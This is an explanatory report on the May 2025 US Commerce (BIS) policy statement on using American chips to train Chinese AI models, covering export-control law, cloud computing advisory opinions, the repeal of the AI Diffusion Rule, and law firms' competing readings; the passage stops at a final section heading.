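# The May 2025 US Commerce Guidance on Using American Chips to Train Chinese AI Models

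## What Commerce announced on 13 May 2025 and the rules it built on

On 13 May 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces most American export controls on commercial goods, published a two-page *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*. In it, BIS (2025) warned that anyone who supplies advanced chips, or help, for training artificial intelligence models on behalf of Chinese companies may need a US license, even if the chips are in a third country. The warning came with conditions about what the supplier knows and about military uses of the model. The statement explained how BIS interprets existing rules and did not change the text of the regulations.

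Such a statement was needed because companies can rent chips as well as buy them. The United States had restricted sales of the most powerful AI chips to China since October 2022. But cloud computing, as the think tank Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes it, lets customers in any country rent the computing power of chips over the internet, with no physical access. A Chinese company that could not lawfully buy Nvidia's best chips could therefore rent them from a data center in Malaysia, for example, and train the same model. BIS had also told industry in writing, in 2009 and again in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export.

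### How American export control reaches a chip abroad

BIS administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The regulations apply to items, which can be goods, software or technical know-how. An item that is "subject to the EAR" generally stays so after it leaves the United States. Sending it out of the country is an export, sending it from one foreign country to another is a reexport, and changing its use or user within a foreign country is an in-country transfer. Any of these can require a license from BIS, and the party that has to apply may be a foreign company dealing with another foreign company.

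The regulations also cover many items that were never in the United States. Under BIS's foreign direct product rules, a chip from a Taiwanese factory can fall under the EAR because its designers used certain American software, or because the factory uses equipment derived from American technology. Nearly every advanced chip meets at least one of these tests. BIS uses these rules to claim authority over a server that a Taiwanese company built and a Malaysian company owns.

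Whether a shipment needs a license depends first on the item. BIS assigns a code to each item on its control list. Code 3A090.a covers the most powerful AI processors, and 4A090.a covers the computers and circuit boards that contain them. Codes ending in ".z" cover products that have the same computing performance but are listed elsewhere, usually because of an unrelated feature. Many AI servers carry the code 5A992.z. The license requirement also depends on the destination. BIS sorts countries into groups, and Country Group D:5 contains those under a US arms embargo, including China. BIS usually names Macau alongside this group. Catch-all controls in part 744 of the EAR can also require a license for an item that could otherwise ship without one, because of who will use it or for what. Most of these controls depend on the sender's "knowledge", which under the EAR includes awareness of a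 high probability as well as certainty.

The chip controls date from 7 October 2022, when BIS created the codes 3A090 and 4A090 and began requiring licenses to send items under those codes to China. BIS's stated reason was that China was using advanced computing to design weapons and for military planning, logistics and autonomous systems. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which took effect on 17 November 2023, extended the license requirement to several dozen more countries, mostly to stop chips from reaching China through them. It also covered any company with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in a D:5 country or Macau, wherever that company operates. BIS would generally apply a presumption of denial to license applications for these companies and for shipments to D:5 countries and Macau. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced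 Computing Commodities* (2026) later replaced that presumption with case-by-case review for some chips bound for China.

Under the headquarters test, a Chinese cloud company's subsidiary in Singapore could no longer receive the chips without a license. A Singaporean cloud company still could, and could then rent them to Chinese customers as long as it did not trigger the catch-all controls.

### Why renting was not exporting

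The legal basis for that second arrangement was an advisory opinion, a letter in which BIS answers a company's question about how the rules apply to its business. In October 2008 a company asked about "grid" and "cloud" computing. BIS (2009) replied on 13 January 2009, in *Application of EAR to Grid and Cloud Computing Services*, that providing computing capacity is a service not subject to the EAR, because the provider does not ship or transmit any commodity, software or technology to the user. If the provider also sends the customer controlled software, or a manual that is not public, that transmission is an export, but the computing itself is still not.

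BIS also concluded from this that the provider is not the exporter of the results a foreign customer takes away, and that it has no duty to ask about the customer's nationality. One license exception for computers did cover remote use, barring nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria from using the exported machines "either physically or computationally". BIS decided that this restriction could not sensibly apply to a cloud in which nobody can tell which machine a given user is on.

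However, BIS also said in the letter that cloud services could need a license under section 744.6 of the EAR, which restricts what "US persons" (American citizens and companies, among others) may do, as well as what they may ship. At the time, a US person needed a license for any service that the person knew would directly assist missile work in certain countries, or chemical or biological weapons work anywhere. Sixteen years later, BIS based the policy statement on the same part of the regulations.

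BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) extended this reasoning to software that customers use on the seller's server, sending in data and receiving results without downloading the program. BIS concluded that the software is not exported, although technology might still cross the border. Without an export, BIS had no basis for requiring a license, even when the users were foreign government bodies and the program was a restricted encryption product. DeButts (2014) counted the opinion as BIS's third on cloud services and thought it completed the agency's explanation of how providers could serve customers abroad without export authorization.

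Both opinions are hard to fault as readings of the word "export", but they come from a time when the government worried about hardware and code leaving the country and treated computing power as a utility. The 2022 controls changed that by restricting certain chips because of the computing they can do. Under the opinions and the controls together, BIS would refuse a Chinese company the chip but have no general objection to that company using all of the chip's computing power.

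After the October 2022 rule, *Addressing Gaps in U.S. Export Controls*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, pointed out that the government had not banned access to chips through cloud companies, and set out options from waiting to licensing all such services. *Controlling Access to Advanced Compute via the Cloud*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, advised against restricting cloud services for Chinese entities under the controls of the time, as infeasible and possibly harmful. BIS raised the problem itself in the October 2023 rule, asking the public what further regulation might address customers who develop large AI models on rented computers, and how a cloud provider could tell that a customer was doing so.

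The gap remained after the policy statement. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), traced it to the 2009 and 2014 opinions and concluded that, until November 2026, US export controls did not bar data centers from offering remote access to users in places where shipping the chips would have required a license.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

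In its last week in office, the Biden administration had issued a much larger regulation, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. The rule would have required a license to send advanced chips anywhere in the world and sorted destinations into three groups, which lawyers came to call tiers (BIS, 2025). Eighteen partners, including Japan, Germany, Taiwan and the United Kingdom, would have received chips more or less freely, through an exception or a presumption of approval. D:5 countries and Macau would have faced a presumption of denial. Each of the remaining countries, including Portugal and Mexico, would have been capped at 790 million units of total processing performance (TPP), the EAR's measure of a chip's computing power, for the years 2025 to 2027. That is about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips.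 A government that gave Washington assurances could have doubled its country's cap, and data center operators that BIS had vetted would have had their own allocations.

The rule also covered renting chips to train the most advanced models. It controlled the export of a powerful closed model's weights, the numbers that training produces. A cloud company had to treat it as a warning sign if a customer from outside the partner countries wanted help training such a model. The customer might transfer the weights to a country for which a license was required, and the cloud company would then have aided a violation. Buyers who received chips under the partner-country exception had to certify that they would not rent them to anyone from outside the partner group for such training without BIS's permission. The Trump administration dropped these provisions along with the rest of the rule, which helps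 explain why a statement on training for Chinese companies came out the same day.

Commerce argued that the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies with paperwork and damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". The chip industry had been making similar arguments for months. Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* reported Nvidia's view that the rule would manipulate market outcomes and weaken American leadership. It also quoted Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who had told senators a few days earlier that "winning diffusion instead of stopping diffusion" seemed directionally right. The Decoder noted that the announcement came during President Trump's visit to Saudi Arabia. Humain, a new Saudi state company, was announcing plans there for hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips, several times the default cap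 for a whole country.

On 13 May Commerce announced the repeal of the AI Diffusion Rule but did not yet carry it out. Jeffery Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, instructed enforcement officials not to enforce the rule, and the agency promised a regulation to formalize the repeal and a replacement at some later date. The rule's text stayed in the regulations until the November 2026 rule formally repealed it.

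This caused confusion. The older chip controls still applied, as Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) told the law firm's clients that month. But when BIS drafted the AI Diffusion Rule, it had put the most powerful chips under the new worldwide requirement and narrowed a separate provision on Chinese-headquartered companies abroad to cover mainly less powerful ones. With the worldwide requirement unenforced, the printed text left it unclear whether a Chinese company's overseas subsidiary still needed a license for the top chips. A little over a year later, in guidance dated 31 May 2026, BIS said that it did and that the 2023 requirement had applied throughout. According to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), this closed an ambiguity that the rollback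 had created.

### Three documents and a reworded press release

BIS issued three guidance documents with the announcement. One was the policy statement on training. Another, *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), is meant to help companies keep their chips from reaching forbidden buyers. It lists warning signs and checks, and reprints most of the policy statement. In it, BIS acknowledged that it had widened the chip controls beyond China partly because Chinese parties were "accessing datacenters with advanced ICs" (integrated circuits, or chips).

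The remaining document, which drew most of the attention, concerns Chinese chips. BIS's *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025) is named after a provision of the EAR that forbids people to buy, sell, finance, service or use an item when they know that a violation of the regulations has occurred, or is about to occur, in connection with it. BIS argued that a chip that meets the 3A090 threshold and has a Chinese designer is probably subject to the EAR, because it was probably designed with American software or made on equipment derived from American technology. Sending the design files to the factory, and the finished chips back to the designer, would then have required licenses. If nobody obtained them, the chip is the product of a violation, and anyone who uses it knowing this commits another. BIS said it would apply this presumption to three Huawei processors, the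 Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D, and exempted people who acquire a chip only to test what it can do.

The guidance is worded in probabilities, but the press release issued with it was blunter. In the first version, Commerce said the guidance made clear that using Huawei's Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" violates US export controls. Commerce removed that sentence within days. The current version, BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), says BIS is alerting industry to "the risks of using PRC advanced computing ICs", with the Ascend chips as an example (PRC stands for the People's Republic of China). It is still dated 13 May, but Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) recorded the update on 16 May.

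The change brought the release into line with the formal guidance, in which BIS wrote that using the chips "risks violating" the controls. The timing suggests that diplomacy also played a part. American and Chinese negotiators had just agreed in Geneva to cut tariffs, and a US claim to police the use of a Chinese product worldwide fit poorly with that agreement. The edit did not calm Beijing. *China accuses US of undermining trade talks with warnings against Huawei chips* (2025), a Bloomberg article carried by The Star, reports that China's Commerce Ministry acknowledged the new wording on 19 May but still demanded that Washington "correct its mistakes".

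Commerce did not change its sentence about American chips. In both versions, BIS promised a warning about the consequences of allowing US chips to be used for "training and inference of Chinese AI models". Inference means running a trained model. The policy statement itself covers only training.

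## What the policy statement says and how it works

BIS begins the statement by saying it has "determined" that access to advanced chips for training AI models "has the potential to enable" military-intelligence uses and weapons of mass destruction in D:5 countries or Macau. The agency does not claim that any particular Chinese model serves such a purpose, and it offers no evidence in the document.

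BIS then lists three activities that may require a license under the catch-all controls:

- sending advanced chips to a cloud provider, or anyone else, knowing that the provider will use them to train models for or on behalf of companies headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau;
- transferring chips that a provider already holds, within the same foreign country, knowing that the recipient will use them for such training;
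- as a US person, giving "support" or doing any work, knowing that it will or may assist such training.

The sentence that introduces the list adds a condition. The activities may require a license when there is knowledge that the model "will be used for a WMD or military-intelligence end use/user" (WMD means weapons of mass destruction). The main difficulty in the text is whether that condition applies to every item in the list, which depends partly on the older regulations behind each one.

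### Sending chips to a cloud provider

For exports to a provider, BIS cites section 744.22(a) of the EAR, from *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*. The control dates from January 2021, when BIS issued *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls*. Nobody may send any item subject to the EAR, even an ordinary laptop, without a license if they know it is intended "entirely or in part" for a military-intelligence end use or end user. The section covers Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia, Syria and Venezuela. This list is shorter than D:5, which also contains Iraq and Libya, for example, and it omits Macau. BIS reviews license applications with a presumption of denial.

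The definitions of "military-intelligence end user" and "military-intelligence end use" are narrow. The first covers intelligence or reconnaissance organizations of the armed services or national guard, and BIS names the Intelligence Bureau of the Joint Staff Department as one Chinese example. The second covers developing, producing, operating or maintaining military equipment in support of such an organization. A model that plans supply routes for the regular Chinese army would normally fall outside both definitions, although military logistics was among BIS's reasons for restricting chips in 2022. Another section, 744.21, deals with China's wider military, but for China it applies only to items on a specific list, according to BIS's overview of part 744. BIS does not cite that section in the policy statement.

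The weapons catch-alls in sections 744.2 to 744.5 require a license for any item that the sender knows will be used for nuclear, missile, or chemical and biological weapons work, or for nuclear propulsion for ships. They cover more countries than the military-intelligence control does. The chemical and biological weapons rule applies worldwide, and the nuclear rule applies everywhere except in countries that BIS exempts.

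All of this was law before May 2025. A company that knowingly shipped servers to Malaysia for the use of Chinese military intelligence already needed a license. BIS added a link between the chip and the model. The regulation restricts items based on their intended use, and in the statement BIS judges a chip's use by what the model trained on it will be used for. A chip that never leaves Malaysia can therefore count as an item for Chinese military intelligence. The phrase "entirely or in part" gives this interpretation some support.

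### Chips the provider already has

Part 744 has long covered in-country transfers too. If a Malaysian cloud provider sells its servers to another Malaysian company, the end user changes, and the provider may need a license.

The policy statement is harder to apply to rented chips, because the provider keeps the servers and, under the 2009 and 2014 advisory opinions, the customer receives a service rather than an item. BIS calls the statement "an update to previous advisory opinions", but it does not name them or say which of their conclusions it has changed. It also never says that remote access is a transfer. One argument for treating it as a transfer is that the Chinese customer has become the end user of the chips. Another is that the provider is still the end user but its end use has changed, from general cloud business to training a model for a military-intelligence body. The second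 argument seems safer because it leaves the old opinions intact. However, BIS writes of use "by the transferee", which describes a buyer of servers better than a customer logging in from Beijing.

BIS did not settle until November 2026 whether a data center's owner or operator needs a license if the center starts providing significant computing power to Chinese companies after the chips have arrived. BIS's rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* requires one.

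### Help from Americans

The "support" item rests on section 744.6, which applies to US persons anywhere, even when no item subject to the EAR is involved. The section, *Restrictions on specific activities of "U.S. persons"* in the online Code of Federal Regulations, forbids them to support weapons of mass destruction, or military intelligence in the countries that section 744.22 covers, without a license. Support includes shipping foreign-made goods to such users, arranging those shipments, and any contract, service or employment that the person knows "may assist or benefit" them, such as financing, servicing or conducting negotiations. A maintenance engineer or a bank could therefore need a license even if they never handle a chip.

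BIS took the words "may assist" from the regulation, where they refer to help for a weapons program or a military-intelligence body, and applied them in the policy statement's list to help with training a model for a Chinese company. Read by itself, that list item would cover an American who helps a Chinese online retailer train a shopping assistant, which section 744.6 plainly does not cover. The item stays within the regulation because the introductory sentence includes a military condition.

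In July 2024, BIS proposed extending section 744.6 to cover help for ordinary military users, military production and intelligence agencies (*End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls*, 2024). Congress had given it the authority to do so, but the text in force in August 2026 still covered only military intelligence and the weapons uses.

### What counts as knowing

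Under BIS's definition, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability that a circumstance exists or will occur, and the government can infer that awareness from a person's "willful avoidance of facts". The standard has been in the EAR since 1996, according to NYU Compliance & Enforcement, a blog on corporate compliance. The same wording has been in the main US law against foreign bribery since 1988, and prosecutors use it against companies that pay a local agent and deliberately avoid asking where the money goes. Chip sales to cloud providers are similar in that the seller deals with the provider and may never meet the provider's customers.

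BIS therefore warns in the statement that exporters "may not self-blind to avoid license requirements". Self-blinding means deliberately avoiding relevant information. A chip seller that tells its sales staff never to ask who will rent the servers is not protected by their ignorance if other facts point to a forbidden use.

### One condition or two

Law firms disagreed within days about whether a chip seller needs a license if it knows that a provider will train a model for a company headquartered in China, but knows nothing about any military use. On a narrow reading of the statement, it doesn't, because the seller must also know that the model will serve a weapons or military-intelligence purpose for the requirement to apply. On a broad reading, knowing that the company is headquartered in China is enough. Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule* treated the military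 use as a requirement, while Miller & Chevalier's *Trade Compliance Flash* left it out.

The grammar supports the narrow reading. The introductory sentence ends in a colon and introduces the list, so its condition should apply to every item. The cited regulations also support this reading, since neither section 744.22(a) nor the definition of support in section 744.6 depends on where a customer has its headquarters. In the diversion guidance of the same day, BIS several times follows a reference to training for Chinese companies with the words "where such activities may support WMD or military-intelligence end uses".

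Another reason is that the policy statement has no sentence "informing" people that they need a license. Sections 744.6 and 744.22 let BIS extend a license requirement to new activities by informing people of it, either through individual notices or in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. BIS did this for Americans who help Chinese chip factories, and Section 744.6 now contains the sentence in which the agency "is hereby informing" them that "a license is required".

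The text also gives the broad reading some support. Near the end of the statement, BIS lists examples of activities that may trigger a license requirement, and one is training AI models for parties headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau, with no mention of military use. The diversion guidance includes a model certification in which a cloud provider declares that it is not giving such parties access to advanced chips for training, again with no military qualification. On the narrow reading, the statement's update to earlier opinions is also a small one, because BIS had already warned in 2009 that cloud services for weapons work could need a license.

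One can argue for the broad result while keeping both conditions by relying on the knowledge standard. BIS has announced that training access has the potential to enable military uses, so a company that has read this and knows its customer is Chinese might be said to know enough about the military use as well. But "potential" is much weaker than "high probability". The argument might work for a lab that advertises its contracts with the Chinese armed forces, but it fails for a video game studio.

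The narrow reading describes the law more accurately, because a policy statement cannot add a requirement that the regulations lack. The broad reading, though, is closer to how BIS apparently wanted companies to behave. A compliance officer who asks customers for the model certification will turn away all kinds of Chinese training business.

### Training without inference

BIS defines training in a footnote as feeding large quantities of data into a model while optimization algorithms evaluate its outputs and improve its performance. Inference, or running the finished model, leaves the model unchanged. A Chinese company might rent chips in Malaysia for several months to train a chatbot, then rent other chips for years to run it. BIS does not mention inference in the statement, although it promised in the press release to address it.

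The statement's failure to cover running models matters little under the narrow reading, because section 744.22 applies to any item intended for military intelligence. A company that knowingly supplies chips on which a Chinese military-intelligence bureau will run a model needs a license whatever the statement covers. The omission matters much more under the broad reading, because a Chinese company could rent any number of chips to run commercial models and would need permission only for training.

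The boundary between training and inference is also less clear than the footnote suggests. In reinforcement learning, now a standard part of training, a model generates many trial answers, which is inference, and then learns from the ones that score well. A Chinese lab could in principle generate the answers on rented American chips and do the optimization on its own hardware in China. BIS's definition doesn't make clear whether the work on the rented chips would count as training.

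BIS set no minimum amount of computing, so the statement covers a small experiment as well as the largest training run. It also did not explain "for or on behalf of". The statement refers to parties "headquartered" in China but, unlike the 2023 chip rule, does not mention parties whose parent companies are headquartered there. It probably covers a Singaporean subsidiary that trains a model for its Chinese parent, but it is less clear whether it covers one that trains a model for its own local business.

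### Legal force and penalties

BIS hedged throughout the statement, writing that the listed activities "may be subject to" authorization and "may trigger" a requirement. The document is guidance, which a company cannot violate, so BIS would have to show a violation of the underlying regulations. The statement still matters in a dispute, because a company that has read it can hardly claim that it didn't know how BIS interprets those regulations.

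BIS mentions civil and criminal enforcement but doesn't list the penalties, which are set by the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. A willful violation is a crime punishable by up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. The maximum civil penalty per violation is $300,000, adjusted for inflation to about $374,000 by 2025, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. For a shipment of thousands of advanced chips, twice the value would be many millions of dollars. BIS can also bar a violator from American exports. Civil cases under the EAR do not usually require proof of intent, but a violation of the catch-alls does require knowledge, because without it no license is required.

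BIS also warns that it may put foreign companies on the Entity List "even where no violation of the EAR occurs", for example for training models that "could support" weapons or military-intelligence uses on behalf of Chinese parties. Suppliers need a license to send a listed company the items its listing covers, and BIS usually refuses. For a data center, that can mean no new American chips and no replacements for broken ones. Section 744.11 already allowed BIS to list companies for acting against US security or foreign policy interests. "Could support" is a standard much easier to meet than knowledge that a model "will be used" for such purposes, and given BIS's own finding about the potential of training, almost any large model might meet it. A foreign cloud provider could therefore lose its supply of chips even if it followed the narrow reading correctly.

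### Red flags and checks for data centers

The diversion guidance gives companies a way to show that they did not ignore warning signs. It lists eleven red flags, facts that should make a seller stop and ask questions. Several describe smugglers' front companies: a buyer with almost no presence online, a large order to a residential address, a freight forwarder listed as the final recipient, a customer that first bought advanced chips only after the October 2022 controls. Another is a data center that cannot show it has the power, cooling and space to run the servers it has ordered. There is also a red flag for any cloud provider that "does not or cannot affirm" that its users are not headquartered in China. Because that flag covers every use of the cloud, including inference, it goes further than anything in the policy statement.

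BIS also recommends that sellers find out when a new customer was incorporated and who owns it, and get written confirmation that the data center can run the equipment. It considers site visits or independent auditors a best practice. It advises extra scrutiny of data centers able to run more than 10 megawatts of advanced servers. A server with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips draws about 10 kilowatts, so the threshold corresponds to roughly 8,000 chips, not counting the power used for cooling.

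### A hypothetical: 2,000 chips in Malaysia

In a hypothetical case from the summer of 2025, an American company sells servers with 2,000 H100 chips to a Malaysian-owned cloud provider near Kuala Lumpur. The provider rents all of them to an AI lab headquartered in Beijing, which trains a language model on them. An American engineer employed by the provider keeps the servers running. BIS did not then require a license to ship such chips just because they were going to Malaysia, so whether anyone needs a license depends on the catch-alls. The table shows who does.

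| What the parties know | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows that the lab is Chinese, and nothing points to it | Nobody | Nobody |
| Only the provider knows that the lab is Chinese; no sign of military use | Nobody | Provider |
| All three know that the lab is Chinese; no sign of military use | Nobody | Seller, provider and engineer |
| All three know that the lab is Chinese; only the provider knows that the model is for Chinese military intelligence | Provider | Seller, provider and engineer |
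| All three know that the model is for Chinese military intelligence | Seller, provider and engineer | Seller, provider and engineer |

The readings disagree most in the third row, which is also the most ordinary case: a commercial lab, a commercial model and no secrets.

The provider's entries assume that renting out chips can be an in-country transfer. If it cannot, the provider never needs a license for the rental itself, and BIS can act against it only through the Entity List. The seller's knowledge counts at the time of export, so if the seller learns of the military contract a month after delivery, the original shipment stays lawful, but sending spare parts for those servers would then require a license. The engineer's work is ongoing, so once she learns of the contract, she has to stop or get a license, which BIS would presumably refuse.

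The seller in the top row is at more risk than it appears. If the provider had declined to confirm that it had no Chinese customers, and the seller had shipped anyway without asking more, BIS could argue that the seller had avoided learning the facts. The size of the order would not have been a warning sign, because 2,000 chips need about 2.5 megawatts, a quarter of BIS's threshold for extra scrutiny.

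If the lab rented the chips only to run a finished commercial model, nobody would need a license even on the broad reading. The November 2026 rule changed most of these answers. The seller now needs a license to ship to a Malaysian-owned provider in any case. The rental also exceeds the computing threshold described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), so a seller or provider that knows the lab is Chinese needs a license even if the model has no military use.

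## How lawyers, companies and governments read the guidance

American law firms produced much of the public commentary on the policy statement in May 2025, because their clients needed to know whether to change anything. More than half a dozen firms published alerts within ten days. Firms write such alerts partly to attract business, so their warnings about enforcement warrant some skepticism. Some firms thought BIS had only repeated old rules, while others thought it had made those rules stricter in practice without rewriting them. In Congress, members who wanted to stop Chinese companies from renting American chips kept pressing for a new law, which suggests that they did not think the policy statement was enough.

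### A restatement of existing law

Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* called the three guidance documents "largely a restatement of existing policy". This view is easy to defend for the training statement because BIS had not changed the regulations. A company that needed no license for a shipment on 12 May 2025 still needed none on 14 May.

The law firm Sheppard Mullin also thought the guidance repeated existing controls, but it went further on renting. *Throwing Away the Toaster*, its alert in the National Law Review, compares dropping the AI Diffusion Rule to throwing out a working toaster before buying a new one. Without the rule, the firm saw no export control on renting out computing power, and thought owners could put lawfully obtained chips "to any purpose", including AI development in China. It cited BIS's October 2023 reply to a comment that China could rent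 the equivalent of a supercomputer. BIS said it was concerned and was still evaluating a regulatory response, which suggests that its rules did not already cover renting. That inference is sound for ordinary commercial training, but "any purpose" goes too far, because section 744.6 still barred Americans from knowingly helping Chinese military intelligence, with or without a shipment.

A&O Shearman's *AI diffusion rule rescinded* also stressed continuity, but only with the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS never enforced. The firm saw no departure from BIS's policy "under the Rule" in how closely the agency would watch chip deals around the world. It did notice that the training statement mentioned foreign cloud providers, whereas earlier rules and guidance had referred only to American ones.

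Jenner's own summary of the training statement fits poorly with the word "restatement". Jenner wrote that a license may be necessary when the exporter knows that a model "has the potential to enable" military-intelligence or weapons uses. BIS used "potential" only in its general finding, not in the license condition. A test based on potential would have greatly expanded the old rules, but Jenner was probably summarizing loosely.

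### Notice without a new rule

WilmerHale's *US Export Controls On "AI Diffusion" Officially Paused* (2025) argued that the documents, though not regulations, "confer 'knowledge' on the exporter community" and so can trigger license requirements. On this view, BIS can bring more transactions under the catch-all controls just by telling exporters things they could previously claim not to have known.

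Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* turned the guidance into a two-step procedure for exporters. The exporter first asks whether anyone will use the chips to train models for a customer located or headquartered in China or another D:5 country. The firm treated such use as a red flag that calls for more investigation. Given that red flag, the exporter then has to judge whether it knows that the model will serve military intelligence or a weapons program. Morrison Foerster thought ignoring the red flag could be enough for BIS to bring a case.

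In the hypothetical sale of 2,000 chips to a Malaysian provider, a seller following this procedure would ask about the Beijing lab's work. If the answers and the public record showed no military connection, the seller could ship without a license. If it never asked, BIS could use that against it. Both conditions still apply, but the seller now has more to check because the lab is Chinese. This reading fits the text better than one that drops the military condition, and it gives the statement a practical effect, which the restatement view does not.

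Gibson Dunn's *BIS Initiates Rescission of AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) called the three documents "regulatory in effect" and cited a precedent from 2022. That year, BIS published a list of 73 planes whose flights to Russia had broken the export rules. It warned that anyone who refueled or repaired one could violate General Prohibition 10, the provision behind the Huawei guidance. The warning alarmed insurers and lenders as well as mechanics.

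The comparison works well for the Huawei guidance, in which BIS named three chips, but less well for the training guidance. A mechanic could check an aircraft against the list, but a chip seller reading the training statement learns only that Chinese AI training in general might have military uses. Gibson Dunn's own prediction of "aggressive BIS enforcement" based on General Prohibition 10 is mainly about Chinese chips.

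Other firms used stronger language. Miller & Chevalier wrote that BIS "quietly expands" the catch-all controls and might "impute" knowledge to cloud providers in some cases. Mayer Brown's *US Commerce Department Announces New Export Compliance Expectations Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2025) referred to actions "newly identified as violations of US law", which overstates the guidance, since it mostly says "may". A&O Shearman explained more carefully that skipping the recommended checks is not itself a violation, but that BIS could treat the omission as willful avoidance of facts, and therefore as knowledge.

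The firms had some evidence that enforcement would become tougher. WilmerHale reported that a senior BIS official had recently promised larger penalties where exporters had failed to do adequate checks or where red flags were present. Miller & Chevalier noted that on 13 May the Justice Department made trade and customs offenses a priority for its white-collar prosecutors. The department also extended its whistleblower awards to cover corporate sanctions offenses and trade fraud.

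### Which firms required a military use

Most firms took the narrow reading, under which the exporter must know of both a Chinese customer and a military or weapons use. Gibson Dunn listed the two conditions separately, joined by "and". Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule* also kept both conditions, but advised companies to confirm "affirmatively" that no forbidden use exists, which is a stricter standard than the regulation's.

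Hughes Hubbard's *BIS Lays Groundwork for More High Probability Based Enforcement* (2025) came close to reading the guidance as setting a single condition. It said that BIS's finding about the potential of training would trigger the catch-all controls, and that chips used to train models for Chinese companies may need a license. It did not list knowledge of a military use as a separate requirement.

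Several alerts include the military condition in one place and omit it in another. The opening summary of Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* (2025) mentions only knowledge that the model is for companies from China, Russia or another embargoed country, and the military condition appears further down. Mayer Brown's alert follows the same pattern. WilmerHale's alert states both conditions in the body but omits the military one from its closing forecast.

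| What the exporter must know | Commentators |
|---|---|
| Training for a Chinese company, and a military-intelligence or weapons use | Gibson Dunn, Morrison Foerster, A&O Shearman, Baker McKenzie, Kirkland & Ellis, Akin, Reed Smith |
| Both in the detailed account, but only the training in a summary or forecast | WilmerHale, Mayer Brown, Crowell & Moring |
| Training for a Chinese company, with no separate military condition spelled out | Miller & Chevalier, Hughes Hubbard |

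The law firms' inconsistent alerts may have influenced companies' decisions more than the firms intended. An executive who read only Crowell's summary would have thought that training any AI model for a Chinese company required a license, and might have turned away customers the company could legally serve.

### The advice to clients

Much of the advice was about identifying the customer. Kharon, a company that sells data for screening business partners, told the industry to look for hidden Chinese ownership and to verify what customers declare about end users and end uses. Hughes Hubbard suggested reading "for or on behalf of" as "directly or indirectly", so a check that stopped at a Singaporean reseller would not be enough. The firm also warned foreign data centers to expect more questions from chip suppliers. Suppliers would want to rule out known violations and anything that American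 officials might later call a "high probability" of one.

Fewer commentators discussed what customers do with the chips. Miller & Chevalier suggested that chip makers, resellers and cloud providers consider updating their procedures for cases where their products or services are used to train models for Chinese companies. To follow that advice, a provider has to ask what customers are running as well as who they are. Kharon recommended learning about Chinese military-intelligence organizations to infer risks. It also described the statement as covering chips used to "train or run" models, although BIS wrote only about training.

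Akin pointed out that BIS did not mean its suggested assurances to replace the certifications that exporters already used. Exporters could add them where useful, and a customer's refusal to answer might be a red flag. Gibson Dunn advised companies to write new contracts with the replacement for the AI Diffusion Rule in mind. It expected the replacement to keep some features of the old rule, such as extra checks and reporting for buyers of many chips. Mayer Brown suggested that BIS's Validated End User program, under which the agency approves trusted data centers in advance, might offer a way around the uncertainty.

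The law firms mostly told clients to ask customers more questions and keep records of the answers, and did not tell them to refuse every Chinese customer.

### Chip makers, cloud companies and Beijing

Most of the corporate objections in press coverage of the announcement were to the AI Diffusion Rule. TechRepublic's *Trump Rescinds Biden's AI Diffusion Rule, Huawei Chip Exports Crackdown Remains* reported that Nvidia had called the rule misguided in January and that Microsoft had asked in February for freer sales to allied countries. Both complaints came before the training statement, so they aren't evidence of how either company read it.

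According to Sheppard Mullin's alert, some large AI infrastructure companies had lobbied against the AI Diffusion Rule because they had data center projects in countries such as Malaysia, Brazil and India. The firm expected cloud providers in Southeast Asia to want to sell to China, the region's largest customer, and to consider Huawei chips if using American ones meant they couldn't. The guidance's warning was limited to military uses, so it didn't affect most of that business.

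In China, too, the Huawei guidance drew a stronger response than the warning about training. *US claim of using Huawei AI chips 'anywhere' breaks its export controls* (2025), published by the Chinese state media outlet Global Times on 14 May, mentions the training warning but focuses its headline on Huawei. It quotes a Chinese expert who calls the American claim "long-arm jurisdiction", an attempt to apply American law abroad. Five days later, China's Commerce Ministry also complained about the Huawei wording. The emphasis is understandable, since the Huawei guidance concerned a Chinese company's products, while the training statement concerned American chips.

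In Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Chip Guidance Signals Aggressive Enforcement on the Way, Law Firms Say* (2025), the American law firm Akin suggested that the administration might also be using the Huawei document as diplomatic leverage, because countries that disliked Washington's security terms for American chips would find it legally risky to buy Huawei's instead.

### Congress and the case that a warning was too weak

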